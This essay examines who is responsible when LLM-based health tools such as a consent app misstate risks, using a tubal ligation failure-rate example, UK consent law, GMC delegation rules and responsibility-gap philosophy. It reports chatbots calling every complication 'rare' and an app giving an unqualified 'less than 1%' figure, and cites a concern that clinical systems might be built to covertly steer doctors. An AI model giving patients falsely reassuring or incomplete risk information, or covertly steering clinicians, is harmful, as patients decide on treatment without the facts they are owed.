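# Who is responsible when an automated health system misinforms patients about risk

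## How automated systems tell patients about risk, and what responsibility means here

An automated health system is software that gives patients health information or advice, or drafts it for a clinician to send. Examples include chatbots that answer questions about symptoms, calculators that estimate the chance of a complication, and programs that write replies to patients' messages. Many of them run on large language models (LLMs), which generate fluent text that is sometimes false. Much of the information they give patients concerns risk, such as how often an operation fails, what harm a drug may cause, or whether a symptom needs prompt attention. If such a statement is wrong and a patient acts on it, someone ought to be held responsible for the error, but it is often unclear who.

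Part of the demand for these systems comes from workload. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reported that patient messages to clinicians rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits also rose, so the messages did not seem to replace them.

### Three arrangements

Systems differ in where they place the human check, and the difference affects who could have stopped an error.

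Under prior approval, a clinician reads each message before the patient sees it. Drafting tools inside electronic health records work this way. Epic Systems, a large supplier of record software to US hospitals, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many US health systems have since adopted the tool, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians made fairly little use of the drafting function and nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

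Under later review, a clinician checks a record after the patient has read the information. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Consent-GPT*, proposed an app of this kind as an alternative to the hurried junior doctors who now explain many operations. The patient would talk to the app in the weeks before surgery. The doctor would receive a transcript and confirm the main points on the day. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of part of this idea for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than patients who had only the usual talk with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, searched the literature up to mid-2024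 and found only 27 studies of digital consent, eight of them on AI. They judged the AI tools not yet suitable for use without medical oversight.

In the remaining arrangement, a patient at home asks a general-purpose chatbot about contraception, infertility or an operation, and nobody checks what the chatbot says. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) reports that many patients now do this. The patient may not yet have a treating physician, meaning a doctor who will carry out or direct their care.

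Requiring approval before a message goes out can keep a misleading statement from reaching the patient, while later review can only correct a belief the patient may have held for weeks. The correction is still useful if it comes before the operation.

### How risk information goes wrong

The most obvious fault is leaving out a risk. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, summarises a 2024 test in which Roberts and colleagues had three chatbots write consent letters for seven cosmetic operations. ChatGPT-4 covered 92% of the complications on a British surgical association's list but only 52% of those in an American society's consent documents, so how much it appeared to omit depended heavily on which list was used. The letters could also falsely reassure patients, because ChatGPT labelled every complication "rare", including the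 common ones. Newer models have long since replaced those tested.

A wrong number is easier to define, and easier for a clinician with a reference to catch, but readable prose can hide it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) describes an evaluation of AI-simplified hospital discharge documents. The summaries were easier for patients to read than the originals, but clinicians found inaccuracies, omissions and potentially dangerous errors in them.

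A risk figure that is correct for some patients can mislead others, and this is harder to spot than a figure that is simply wrong. The figure may lack a time frame, so the patient cannot tell whether it covers a month or a lifetime. Or it may come from people who differ from her in age or had a different version of the operation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that an entirely accurate answer can still mislead if it leaves out an alternative or describes one in a biased way.

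### Jane and the failure rate

Allen, Earp and colleagues published parts of a simulated conversation to show how Consent-GPT might work. The patient, Jane, has three children and no past medical history. She wants a tubal ligation, an operation that closes or cuts the fallopian tubes so that egg and sperm cannot meet. The app describes it as "quite effective, with a less than 1% failure rate", but doesn't give the period that rate covers. It also doesn't specify what the surgeon will do, since the tubes may be "blocked, tied or cut".

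The best-known long-term evidence comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), published as *The risk of pregnancy after tubal sterilization* (1996). The investigators followed 10,685 women for 8 to 14 years and identified 143 failures. Across all methods, the probability of pregnancy was 5.5 per 1,000 procedures (0.55%) in the first year and 18.5 per 1,000 (1.85%) over ten years, so "less than 1%" is true for the first year but not for the full ten. Jane needs the ten-year figure because she wants no more pregnancies.

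A patient could not have worked out the ten-year rate from the first-year rate. If the first-year rate of 0.55% had held steady, about 5.4% of the women would have conceived within ten years (1 − 0.9945¹⁰). The observed figure is about a third of that, because conceptions became less frequent with time. A patient given the first-year rate without its time period will underestimate her long-term risk if she takes it for a lifetime rate, and overestimate it if she assumes it applies every year and multiplies.

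The risk of pregnancy after sterilisation depends as much on the method as on the period. In CREST, the ten-year risk ranged from 7.5 per 1,000 after unipolar coagulation, which burns the tube with an electric current, to 36.5 per 1,000 after clips. Among women sterilised young with bipolar coagulation, which confines the current to the tips of the forceps, it was 54.3 per 1,000.

Other clips fail less often. *Long-Term Failure Rates of Interval Filshie Clips* reports on 547 women with the Filshie clip and gives failure rates of 3.8 per 1,000 after one year and 9.8 after ten. The sample is small, and the true ten-year rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 23.3. The ten-year estimate falls to 2.8 if one counts only pregnancies the researchers could verify. Surgeons in the UK prefer clips or rings, according to the case report *Placenta accreta after postpartum tubal sterilisation and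 Novasure® endometrial ablation*. So if Jane is a British patient whose surgeon uses Filshie clips, the app's sentence may well be true for ten years.

However, *Pregnancy after Tubal Sterilization in the United States, 2002 to 2015* (Schwarz, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports newer estimates from a national survey of women aged 15 to 44. In the survey's latest wave, an estimated 2.9% of those who had been sterilized became pregnant within a year of the operation and 8.4% within ten years. By these estimates, the app's rate is wrong even for the first year.

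| Study and group | Pregnant within 1 year | Pregnant within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, all methods | 0.55% | 1.85% |
| CREST, unipolar coagulation | – | 0.75% |
| CREST, clips | – | 3.65% |
| CREST, bipolar coagulation, sterilised young | – | 5.43% |
| *Long-Term Failure Rates of Interval Filshie Clips*, all reported pregnancies | 0.38% | 0.98% |
| Schwarz and colleagues, 2013–2015 survey wave | 2.9% | 8.4% |

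The survey relies on women's recall and does not separate types of procedure, as Medical Brief noted. It is also known to miss abortions, which would lower its estimate. O'Dwyer (2024), a family physician, thinks the rates need validation. But the familiar claim that sterilisation is more than 99% effective has a weakness too, since it rests largely on data from the 1980s, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The app's "less than 1%" restates that claim as a failure rate.

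Human writers also get time frames wrong. *Up to 1 in 20 People Can Get Pregnant After Tubal Sterilization*, a news item for clinicians, gives a range of 2.9% to 5.2% for pregnancy rates within one year of surgery. The study's abstract gives that range for the share of women in each survey wave who reported a pregnancy at any time after the operation.

Jane's conversation has other problems besides the failure rate. The app first tells her that the operation will not affect her menstrual cycle, though the same message lists "post-tubal ligation syndrome", a disputed set of menstrual complaints, among the risks. The app mentions pain after the operation only after Jane writes that she feels lied to about pain and about her periods. It then also weakens its earlier claim, saying that most women see no change in their periods. The printed excerpts never mention ectopic pregnancy, in which the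 embryo implants outside the womb and can endanger the mother. CREST recorded 47 ectopic pregnancies, a ten-year probability of 7.3 per 1,000.

### What a patient has a right to know

Whether any of this wronged Jane depends on what someone owed her. Under the rule of informed consent, a doctor may treat a competent adult only with that person's voluntary and informed agreement. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) lists five conditions: the patient must be capable of deciding, have the relevant information, understand it, act free of coercion, and be able to communicate the decision. Software can help inform the patient, but as *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) points out, it cannot establish capacity or voluntariness.

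For a long time UK courts let doctors decide which information was relevant. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. In *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, largely extended this test from treatment to warnings about risk. A Hong Kong case begun in 1986, *Ho Yee-sup and another v Dr May Chan*, shows what that meant for someone like Jane. The plaintiffs complained that nobody had warned them that sterilisation might fail. The court dismissed the claim after hearing that a responsible body of local specialists would not have mentioned the 1% failure rate (it also found that the doctors had given a warning). By that standard, leaving out a time frame would hardly count as negligence, provided other doctors left it out too.

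The UK Supreme Court ended this approach to disclosure in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Lords Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, and she had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention it because she thought grave harm to the baby very unlikely and expected that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. During delivery the baby's shoulders stuck and the umbilical cord was partly or wholly blocked for 12 minutes, and the boy has cerebral palsy.

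The Scottish courts, which had found for the health board, looked at the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court had the same evidence but looked at the risk of the dystocia itself, an emergency that also endangers the mother. As with Jane's one-year and ten-year rates, much depended on the choice of number.

Since *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives to it. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second test comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and risked losing the sight of the other. Kerr and Reed accepted that medical expertise settles what the risks of an operation are,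 but not whether the patient should be told about them, because the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run.

The judgment affects software that recites rates in several ways. The materiality of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on the kind of harm, what the patient hopes to gain and the alternatives. The doctor must have a dialogue with the patient, and supplying a mass of technical facts or getting a form signed is not enough. The doctor also cannot wait for the patient to ask the right question, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask it. Jane, for example, heard about pain only because she complained.

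Doctors need not disclose risks in an emergency, when a patient makes clear that they do not want to know, or in the rare case where disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health. The court also considered the objection that consultations are too short for this discussion. It replied that the law must require hurried doctors, in particular, to pause and have it. This shortage of time is a large part of why apps are appealing.

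On this test, a ten-year failure rate is probably material to Jane, who wants to end childbearing permanently. *What Are the Chances You'll Get Pregnant After a Tubal Ligation?* (Fernandez, 2024) reports that contraceptive implants and intrauterine devices (IUDs) fail less often than tubal surgery. The app names IUDs as an alternative but gives no failure rate for them. The second limb of the test may matter even more. Jane tells the app that the operation sounds invasive and that she does not want to upset her partner. Once those words are in her medical record, her doctor can hardly claim to have had no way of knowing what troubled her.

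### Who might answer, and for what

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which on the usual account requires that a person could have known what was going wrong and could have done something about it. Professional accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can restrict or end one's career, which for UK doctors is the General Medical Council. Legal liability means having to compensate someone. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm as a result. Jane would therefore have to show that the right figure would have changed her decision. Mrs Montgomery could point to her obstetrician's evidence that her patient would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

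The three can fall on different parties. Mrs Montgomery attributed her son's injuries to McLellan's negligence, but the defendant was the health board that employed McLellan. A related idea is ultimate responsibility, the duty to make sure a task was done properly, which stays with a person who has delegated the task.

Several parties could be blamed for the failure rate the app gave Jane. The treating physician knows her age and method, and could have replaced the app's figure with one that fits both. The health organisation (the hospital or practice that runs the app) chose it and decides how much time doctors have to read transcripts. Kerr and Reed observed that treatment now depends partly on decisions about resources and administration, which people generally see as institutional responsibilities. The developer could have made the app state the period and method for every rate it gives.

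The fourth candidate is the system itself, which produced the sentence. On many philosophical accounts, as Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues note, an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility. It also cannot lose a licence or pay damages. If none of the humans meet the usual conditions for blame either, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to be at fault. Jane's case could easily produce one if the developer took the rate from a standard reference, the hospital bought a product that had passed its tests, and the surgeon read the transcript and found nothing plainly false. Each would have a fair excuse, but Jane still would not know her chance of becoming pregnant in the next ten years.

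## The case that the treating physician stays responsible

A widely held view is that Jane's surgeon has no excuse. The surgeon read the transcript and found nothing plainly false, but a doctor must do more than that before operating. Jane needed to know her chance of another pregnancy, and the surgeon had to make sure she did, whoever or whatever had talked to her beforehand. The surgeon still had a duty to check whether Jane had misunderstood, even though the app may have caused the misunderstanding.

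People who hold this view argue partly from what it means to be a professional and partly from the rules that already apply when a doctor hands part of the consent conversation to a colleague.

### What a profession demands

*Can AI systems meet the ethical requirements of professional decision-making* (Gillies and Smith, 2021) compares the limits of AI technologies with the principles in professional codes of conduct, using two case studies. These codes require more than accuracy. For example, *Good medical practice*, the core code of the UK's General Medical Council (GMC), requires a doctor who is not confident of carrying out a delegated task safely to seek help, even after agreeing to do it alone. An app could quote every risk correctly and still lack the judgement to recognise a question beyond its abilities.

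Codes also need enforcement, but the threat of sanctions does not make a program more careful. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, describe how clinicians receive specialised training, keep studying throughout their careers and face sanctions if they fall below the standard. Clinicians are also subject to civil and criminal law. A primary purpose of these requirements is to protect patients, who are vulnerable because they are ill and know less medicine than the clinician does.

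*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. It draws on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. The paper argues that current AI systems do none of these things, so clinicians cannot transfer accountability to them. Clinical judgement involves responsibility for what one knows, for one's relationship with the patient, and for deciding wisely in the particular case. Software cannot bear any of these responsibilities.

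So far this only rules out the machine. A better reason for choosing the physician comes from what patients trust doctors to do. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, start from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together, and derive four obligations from it. The doctor must:

- understand how the patient's condition bears on the need for treatment, in general and in this patient's case;
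- have sources of evidence that they can trust;
- understand the benefits, the harms and the trade-offs between them;
- explain all this clearly, make sure the patient has understood, and invite the patient to deliberate.

Gundersen and Bærøe regard these as minimum conditions for a patient to be justified in trusting a doctor. Society gives doctors wide discretion over health care, and in return they must ensure that these conditions are met. In Jane's case, the surgeon would have to know the long-term failure rate of the planned method and find out whether Jane has understood it. Neither obligation depends on how the information reached her. If an app has already explained the operation well, the surgeon has less to do, but must still check that the app's explanation was good.

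The surgeon is also well placed to do this because they know Jane's age and the method, will see her before anything irreversible happens, and can postpone the operation. A developer could improve the app for thousands of patients but would not be able to tell that Jane was confused.

### What physicians would need to know about the systems

A doctor who needs grounds for trusting a source has to know something about it. Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, propose that physicians learn how developers build machine-learning systems, which data they use and what limitations the systems have. Ethical problems could follow if doctors do not learn this, or if they allow developers to build black boxes (systems whose workings users cannot inspect).

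In one of their examples, researchers have tried to use data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to predict cardiovascular events in nonwhite populations. The results were biased, overestimating some risks and underestimating others. A doctor who knows where such a figure comes from can warn the patient that it may not fit, but a doctor who sees only a percentage on a screen will probably pass it on.

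If clinicians always withdraw care from babies born extremely early, a system trained on their records may predict that extreme prematurity is always fatal. Parents could then be told that their baby has no chance of survival, when the prediction reflects past decisions to stop treatment rather than the condition itself. A neonatologist who understands the data could recognize this error.

However, some dangers that Char and colleagues describe would be hard for any physician to detect. They recall Volkswagen's software, which reduced a car's nitrogen oxide emissions during tests, and worry that companies might design clinical systems with similar intentions. A system might steer doctors towards actions that improve a hospital's quality scores without improving care, or towards drugs in which its maker has a stake, and the doctors might never know. Studying the training data would not reveal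 this. Doctors can fairly be expected to learn a tool's known weaknesses, but hardly to uncover deception by its manufacturer.

Char and colleagues are also less sure about who owes what to the patient than the physician-centred view requires. They describe clinical medicine as a fiduciary compact in which the physician promises to act in the patient's interest. They write that this obligation has become strained as patients deal more with a health care system than with a particular doctor, and that "notions of personal responsibility have been lost". They add that machine learning makes it increasingly unclear who is party to the compact, "even if physicians are still the ones providing care". They expect the tools to become important actors in treatment and want them held to the same ethical standards as others in health care, perhaps through policy, programming or task forces. They do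 not propose a way to escalate a patient from a machine to a doctor, or conclude that the physician alone must answer for errors.

### The argument from delegation

Surgeons already rely on other people to explain operations. Allen and colleagues describe the usual pattern in the UK. The treating surgeon first discusses the options and the patient's values with the patient, and the surgeon and patient agree in principle on surgery. A second conversation covers the details of the procedure and ends with a signature on the consent form. Surgeons often leave this conversation to a junior doctor, who is qualified but still training under supervision.

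Allen and colleagues argue that a surgeon who uses an app to obtain consent should remain ultimately responsible for valid consent, just as a surgeon who sends a junior doctor does. The surgeon would have to review what the app told the patient and ensure that the patient fully understands it.

The proposal covers only competent adults who use the app voluntarily and on a clinician's advice. The treating clinician takes over any concern the app cannot settle, and assesses the patient if there is doubt about their capacity, voluntariness or understanding. The proposal also applies only where the law allows delegation, which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did not in *Shinal v. Toms*.

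The argument rests on a rule in the GMC's *Decision making and consent*. A doctor may delegate part of the decision-making process, such as sharing detailed information about an intervention, but is "still responsible for making sure" that the patient has received the information they need, has had time and support to consider it, and has consented before treatment begins. The doctor should also check that the patient has a realistic expectation of the outcome. This last check might be the most useful one for Jane. If the surgeon asked how likely she thought she was to become pregnant over the next ten years, her answer would expose a misunderstanding that the surgeon could miss in a quick reading of the transcript.

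Another GMC document, *Delegation and referral*, seems at first to contradict this. Under its guidance, a doctor who properly delegates a task is not accountable for what the colleague who takes it on does or fails to do. The doctor is still accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the steps taken to keep the patient safe and, if they are the responsible consultant, the patient's overall management.

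The two rules are compatible if we treat the delegate's mistake and the surgeon's check separately. If a well-trained junior doctor tells Jane the wrong failure rate, the surgeon is not responsible for that mistake. But if the surgeon then operates without making sure that Jane has the information she needs, the surgeon is responsible for failing to check. The surgeon presumably doesn't have to guarantee that Jane has everything right, since a patient can answer every sensible question correctly and still be mistaken about something. The GMC asks doctors to use their judgement, act in good faith and be able to justify what they did.

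### Could a language model be a delegate?

Before delegating, a doctor has to consider whether the task is suitable. The factors the GMC lists are the nature of the intervention, the complexity of the information, the uncertainty of the outcome, any trusting relationship the patient already has with the doctor or the delegate, and anything unusual about the patient's condition or likely concerns. A common operation on a healthy patient looks like a good candidate. Jane has no more relationship with the app than with a junior doctor she has never met. But the failure rates for her operation vary so much by age and method that even this routine case is more complex than it looks.

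The GMC then sets conditions for the delegate.

**The delegate must be suitably trained and competent.** Allen and colleagues point out that language models do well on tests of medical knowledge even without specifically medical training, but they still want formal assessments of accuracy before any clinical use. When the delegate is human, the GMC advises that the colleague's registration with a regulator, role, grade and training give the surgeon some reassurance of competence. A model has no grade, but it could meet this condition if somebody tested it on the operation in question and repeated the test after each update. An individual surgeon can't do that, so the work would fall to the developer or the hospital.

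**The delegate must know enough about the intervention, its benefits and harms, and the alternatives.** A model has its best chance of beating a junior doctor here, because it can draw on far more medical literature than any trainee has read. It is weaker on local details. For example, it may not have information about which tubal ligation technique this surgeon uses unless someone provides it. It may also produce fluent falsehoods. Allen and colleagues think larger and better medical datasets can reduce this, and they note that the transcript lets others check what the app told the patient. Conversations with junior doctors usually leave no transcript.

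**The delegate must have the skills for a dialogue that meets the GMC's guidance.** A model can converse at any hour without being called away to another ward. Allen and colleagues found its simulated conversations strikingly sensitive, though only anecdotally. They also worry that patients will click through an app as they do privacy policies, and suggest building in attention checks and follow-up questions. The condition seems partly within reach, but a text-based app has only the patient's typed words to go on, so it could miss signs of inattention that a junior doctor in the room might notice.

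**The delegate must feel competent to carry out the task, and must understand and agree that they will refer to the doctor when necessary.** A model does not meet this condition as written, because there is no good reason to think it feels competent and it cannot commit to referring to the doctor. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model could not assess its own abilities as a human delegate does. A developer can imitate the useful part of the condition by programming the app to send certain questions to the surgeon. But the GMC also relies on delegates to say on their own initiative when they doubt their competence, and the doctor should then respond with support, training or other arrangements. A model that is wrong and shows no sign of doubt will not prompt the doctor to respond.

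A language model can satisfy much of what the GMC asks about knowledge and skill, but not the part that depends on a person giving their word. That part matters for delegation, which the GMC defines as asking a colleague to take responsibility for care on one's behalf. The two colleagues share accountability for doing this safely, and an app cannot be accountable in that way.

Allen and colleagues argue that the physician has ultimate but not sole responsibility. They acknowledge an "apparent responsibility gap" where the junior doctor's responsibility used to be. To address it, they call for systems that let clinicians validate the app's work and ask developers to share some liability for harm from software errors.

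The doctor who provides the treatment must make sure that the patient is informed beforehand, so Jane's surgeon would keep that duty even if Consent-GPT counted as a "service" to which the surgeon had referred her. A hospital lawyer would therefore gain the surgeon little by arguing that a referring doctor does not answer for what such a service leaves out. That argument would rest on the GMC's rule about not answering for others' omissions, which covers referral to a service as well as delegation to a colleague. A doctor may refer a patient even to an unregulated service if confident that systems exist to verify its safety and quality.

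### How well the existing arrangement works

Allen and colleagues compare their app with how junior doctors obtain consent in practice, and they cite evidence of poor practice. In a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without sufficient knowledge of its risks. Among surgical interns in Ireland, 57% reported that no senior colleague had ever formally explained the procedure to them, and 73.3% had never taken consent under supervision. Many patients sign the consent form on the morning of the operation or moments before it.

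Senior doctors don't offer a clear standard for which risks to disclose. A systematic review found that surgeons varied widely in which risks they thought patients needed to hear about. The most common complaint about consent is that a complication wasn't properly mentioned.

These findings fairly strongly suggest that an app need not be perfect to be an improvement. The evidence that it would actually improve consent is weaker. Allen and colleagues cite a study in which consent with an AI agent called Gia took 11 fewer days, from referral to completion, than consent with humans. But Gia handled consent to genomic research, which is very different from consent to surgery. In other work, patients spent longer on consent conversations with AI systems, while satisfaction and knowledge stayed high. Allen and colleagues write that research was still needed to directly compare patients' understanding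 after talking to junior doctors and to language models.

The figures on junior doctors may also count against the physician-centred view. The GMC's rules do not apply in Ireland, but Allen and colleagues say the treating physician typically bears ultimate responsibility for valid consent. If that was true in the Irish hospitals, the responsibility alone did not make senior doctors check, since nobody had ever watched most of the interns seek consent. Senior doctors who do not supervise junior colleagues may not read long transcripts from an app either. Allen and colleagues recognise this practical problem and want researchers to measure how much of the surgeon's time the review would take.

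They also suggest that clinicians may become ethically obliged to use language models instead of junior doctors if the models prove superior. The GMC holds doctors accountable for their decision to delegate, which makes sense when a surgeon picks a particular trainee for a particular patient. But the surgeon has no such choice if professional ethics or hospital policy requires every surgeon to use the app. The surgeon could still be responsible for the final check with Jane, but much less plausibly for having trusted the app.

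### From "not the machine" to "the physician"

Even if a machine cannot be responsible, a further argument is needed to show which of the humans and organisations involved is. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article on AI in gastroenterology, denies that AI has moral agency, as *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* does, but places ultimate responsibility with both health professionals and the institutions that deploy the AI. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes accountability as diffused among everyone involved in design, development, deployment and oversight.

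Gundersen and Bærøe examine the most confident version of this position, which they call the ordinary evidence model. In this model, an AI system's output is medical evidence like any other. Regulators approve the system after clinical trials, and doctors then use it with the same judgement they apply to laboratory results or published research. Doctors do not need to know how the system works. The model fits familiar ideas of professional responsibility and clearly divides labour between the people who design systems and the people who use them.

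Gundersen and Bærøe reject the view that the treating physician stays responsible, because doctors cannot secure ethical use of these systems on their own. For instance, a developer may have violated the privacy of the patients whose data trained the system, and a doctor cannot correct that by treating patients carefully. Gundersen and Bærøe add that when a system produces false evidence that leads to a misdiagnosis, it is unclear whether to blame the doctor, the institution that adopted the system, the computer scientists who designed it or the algorithm. They also object that a doctor who cannot follow how an opaque system reached its output can neither judge its uncertainties nor explain them to the patient, and so cannot give a proper account of the decision.

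The comparison with laboratory results weakens the case against the surgeon. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples and a doctor reasonably relies on the report, most people would blame the laboratory. Anyone who holds Jane's surgeon responsible for the app's failure rate has to show that the surgeon could have caught the error, whereas the doctor with the blood report could not have caught the mix-up.

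A surgeon can check many statements about risk without knowing how the model produced them. Failure rates for tubal ligation, for example, are published, so the surgeon can look up a figure like "less than 1%" and ask what period and method it covers. The opacity that troubles Gundersen and Bærøe is a serious problem when a system classifies an X-ray, because the doctor may have no independent way to reach the answer. Personalised estimates are also harder to check. Allen and colleagues suggest that language models could one day adjust a patient's risk of complications for age and other illnesses. If the app told Jane that her risk of complications was 0.7% when it was actually 2%, the surgeon could read that sentence carefully and notice nothing wrong.

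The case for holding the physician responsible is therefore strongest for information that a competent specialist should know or can look up, and weakest for figures that only the system can produce. The physician can still decide whether to rely on such a figure and can tell the patient how uncertain it is. Smith, Birchley and Ives, who treat foreseeability as central, conclude that clinicians and software companies should share moral responsibility for the outcomes.

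### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He observed that we traditionally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for what it does, or else accept that nobody was at fault. Holding someone responsible is fair if they know enough about the machine's behaviour and have enough control over it. An operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes.

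Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Their behaviour depends on both their programming and what they have learned, and they may keep learning after they are sold. Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to assume responsibility for its actions, and that blaming someone anyway would offend our sense of justice. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that its existing concepts of responsibility cannot close.

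A language model fits part of this description. It doesn't necessarily keep learning from each patient, but no programmer writes its sentences, and nobody can list in advance every answer Jane might get. A developer who tested the app on a thousand conversations could still be surprised by the next one.

One reply is that people can be responsible for an unpredictable machine because they knew it was unpredictable when they chose to use it. A hospital that adopts a language model knows that it will sometimes be wrong, even if nobody can say when. The hospital can limit the subjects the app discusses, test the app and arrange for checks. If it does none of this, its failure is an ordinary one, and the technology's novelty doesn't excuse it. This reply is convincing when the hospital was careless, but less so when everyone took sensible precautions and an error still got through.

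Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the gap is several problems with different remedies. Nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain to those affected what happened, public bodies may escape scrutiny, or people may not know their duties to prevent harm or be able to fulfil them. These problems can occur separately. Jane's surgeon, for example, might deserve no blame for the error and still be able to explain it to her. The last problem arises when a surgeon has never learned that reading transcripts is part of the job. Training and better-designed systems could address it before anyone comes to harm.

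In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) described moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technologies, and denied that technology itself creates a gap in responsibility. This may accurately describe how people behave, since they do find ways to respond when machines cause harm, but it is less helpful to a patient who wants to know which person should put things right.

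*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (Maximilian Kiener, 2022) contains the reply that best suits the physician-centred view. Kiener assumed that some AI systems do leave responsibility gaps, and asked whether a person could fill one by taking responsibility, much as a person can give permission by consenting. He rejected an earlier proposal that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, but argued that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, either beforehand or afterwards. On this approach, a surgeon could tell Jane that the information came from a system the surgical team used, that it was wrong, and that the surgeon will explain what happened and deal with the consequences. The surgeon would not have to pretend to have been at fault.

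There may be no responsibility gap in Jane's case. The surgeon seemed to have a fair excuse, having found nothing plainly false, but the GMC's rule required the surgeon to make sure that Jane had the information she needed. The long-term failure rate was available. If the surgeon had a reasonable opportunity to ask Jane what she understood and did not take it, the excuse fails and the surgeon can be held responsible. If the hospital allowed only three minutes for the conversation, the surgeon has a better excuse, but the hospital must justify that limit.

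### What medical regulators have decided

Regulators mostly hold the physician responsible for clinical decisions, but they do not claim that the physician is responsible for everything. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. It also expects the people who create, test and update a technology, "whether developers, employers or doctors", to remain responsible for those aspects once it is in use. The GMC compares AI tools with other medical devices, so it does not treat them as colleagues to whom a doctor could delegate in the full sense.

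This division follows what each party can control, but the GMC can enforce only part of it because its register is limited to doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates. A surgeon who ignores the GMC's expectations risks losing their licence, but a developer who is not on the register faces no such risk.

In March 2026, New Zealand's medical regulator published *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (Medical Council of New Zealand, 2026). It covers technologies that generate content or act autonomously in ways that can influence clinical decisions, which is broad enough to include a consent app. Under the guidance, doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions, and they should be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. In some situations they must also obtain the patient's consent to the use of AI. Judging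 whether a tool suits the individual patient requires more of a doctor than relying on the hospital's approval of the product.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state boards that license doctors in the United States, adopted recommendations in 2024 titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It holds that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations and should be ready to give reasons for following them. The Federation's recommendations guide the state boards but do not bind them. Their wording about a physician who chooses to use AI also fits a doctor opening a diagnostic tool better than a surgeon whose hospital has sent every patient a link.

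Digital Health's *GMC study reveals doctors’ views on the use of AI in medicine* reports that many doctors in research for the GMC felt confident that they could override an AI system and thought that they ultimately remained responsible for patient care. Some expected this to change as the systems grow more sophisticated. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, an interview study with UK clinicians, administrators and AI developers, found that most participants agreed that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for outcomes. They disagreed about how much responsibility should extend to developers and health organisations. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

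Few cases have tested these positions so far. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the GMC received six AI-related complaints about five doctors in the first half of 2026. Two of the complaints from 2025 led to investigations, one of which is still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses, received its first four referrals in 2025 and one more in 2026. With so few cases, it is hard for doctors to predict how a regulator would treat a missed error in a transcript.

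The guidance does not give much detail either. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, describes the guidance for people who use AI in health and social care as limited and mostly aimed at a few disciplines. It asks how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation. Under the GMC's guidance, Jane's surgeon is responsible for making sure she was informed, but the guidance does not specify whether this requires reading the full transcript, asking her a few questions on the morning of surgery, or both.

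## Role definitions, escalation protocols and staff training

A hospital can settle much of the question of who is responsible before patients use the app by writing down who does each part of the work and how much time they have for it. Otherwise, the work tends to fall to the last clinician involved.

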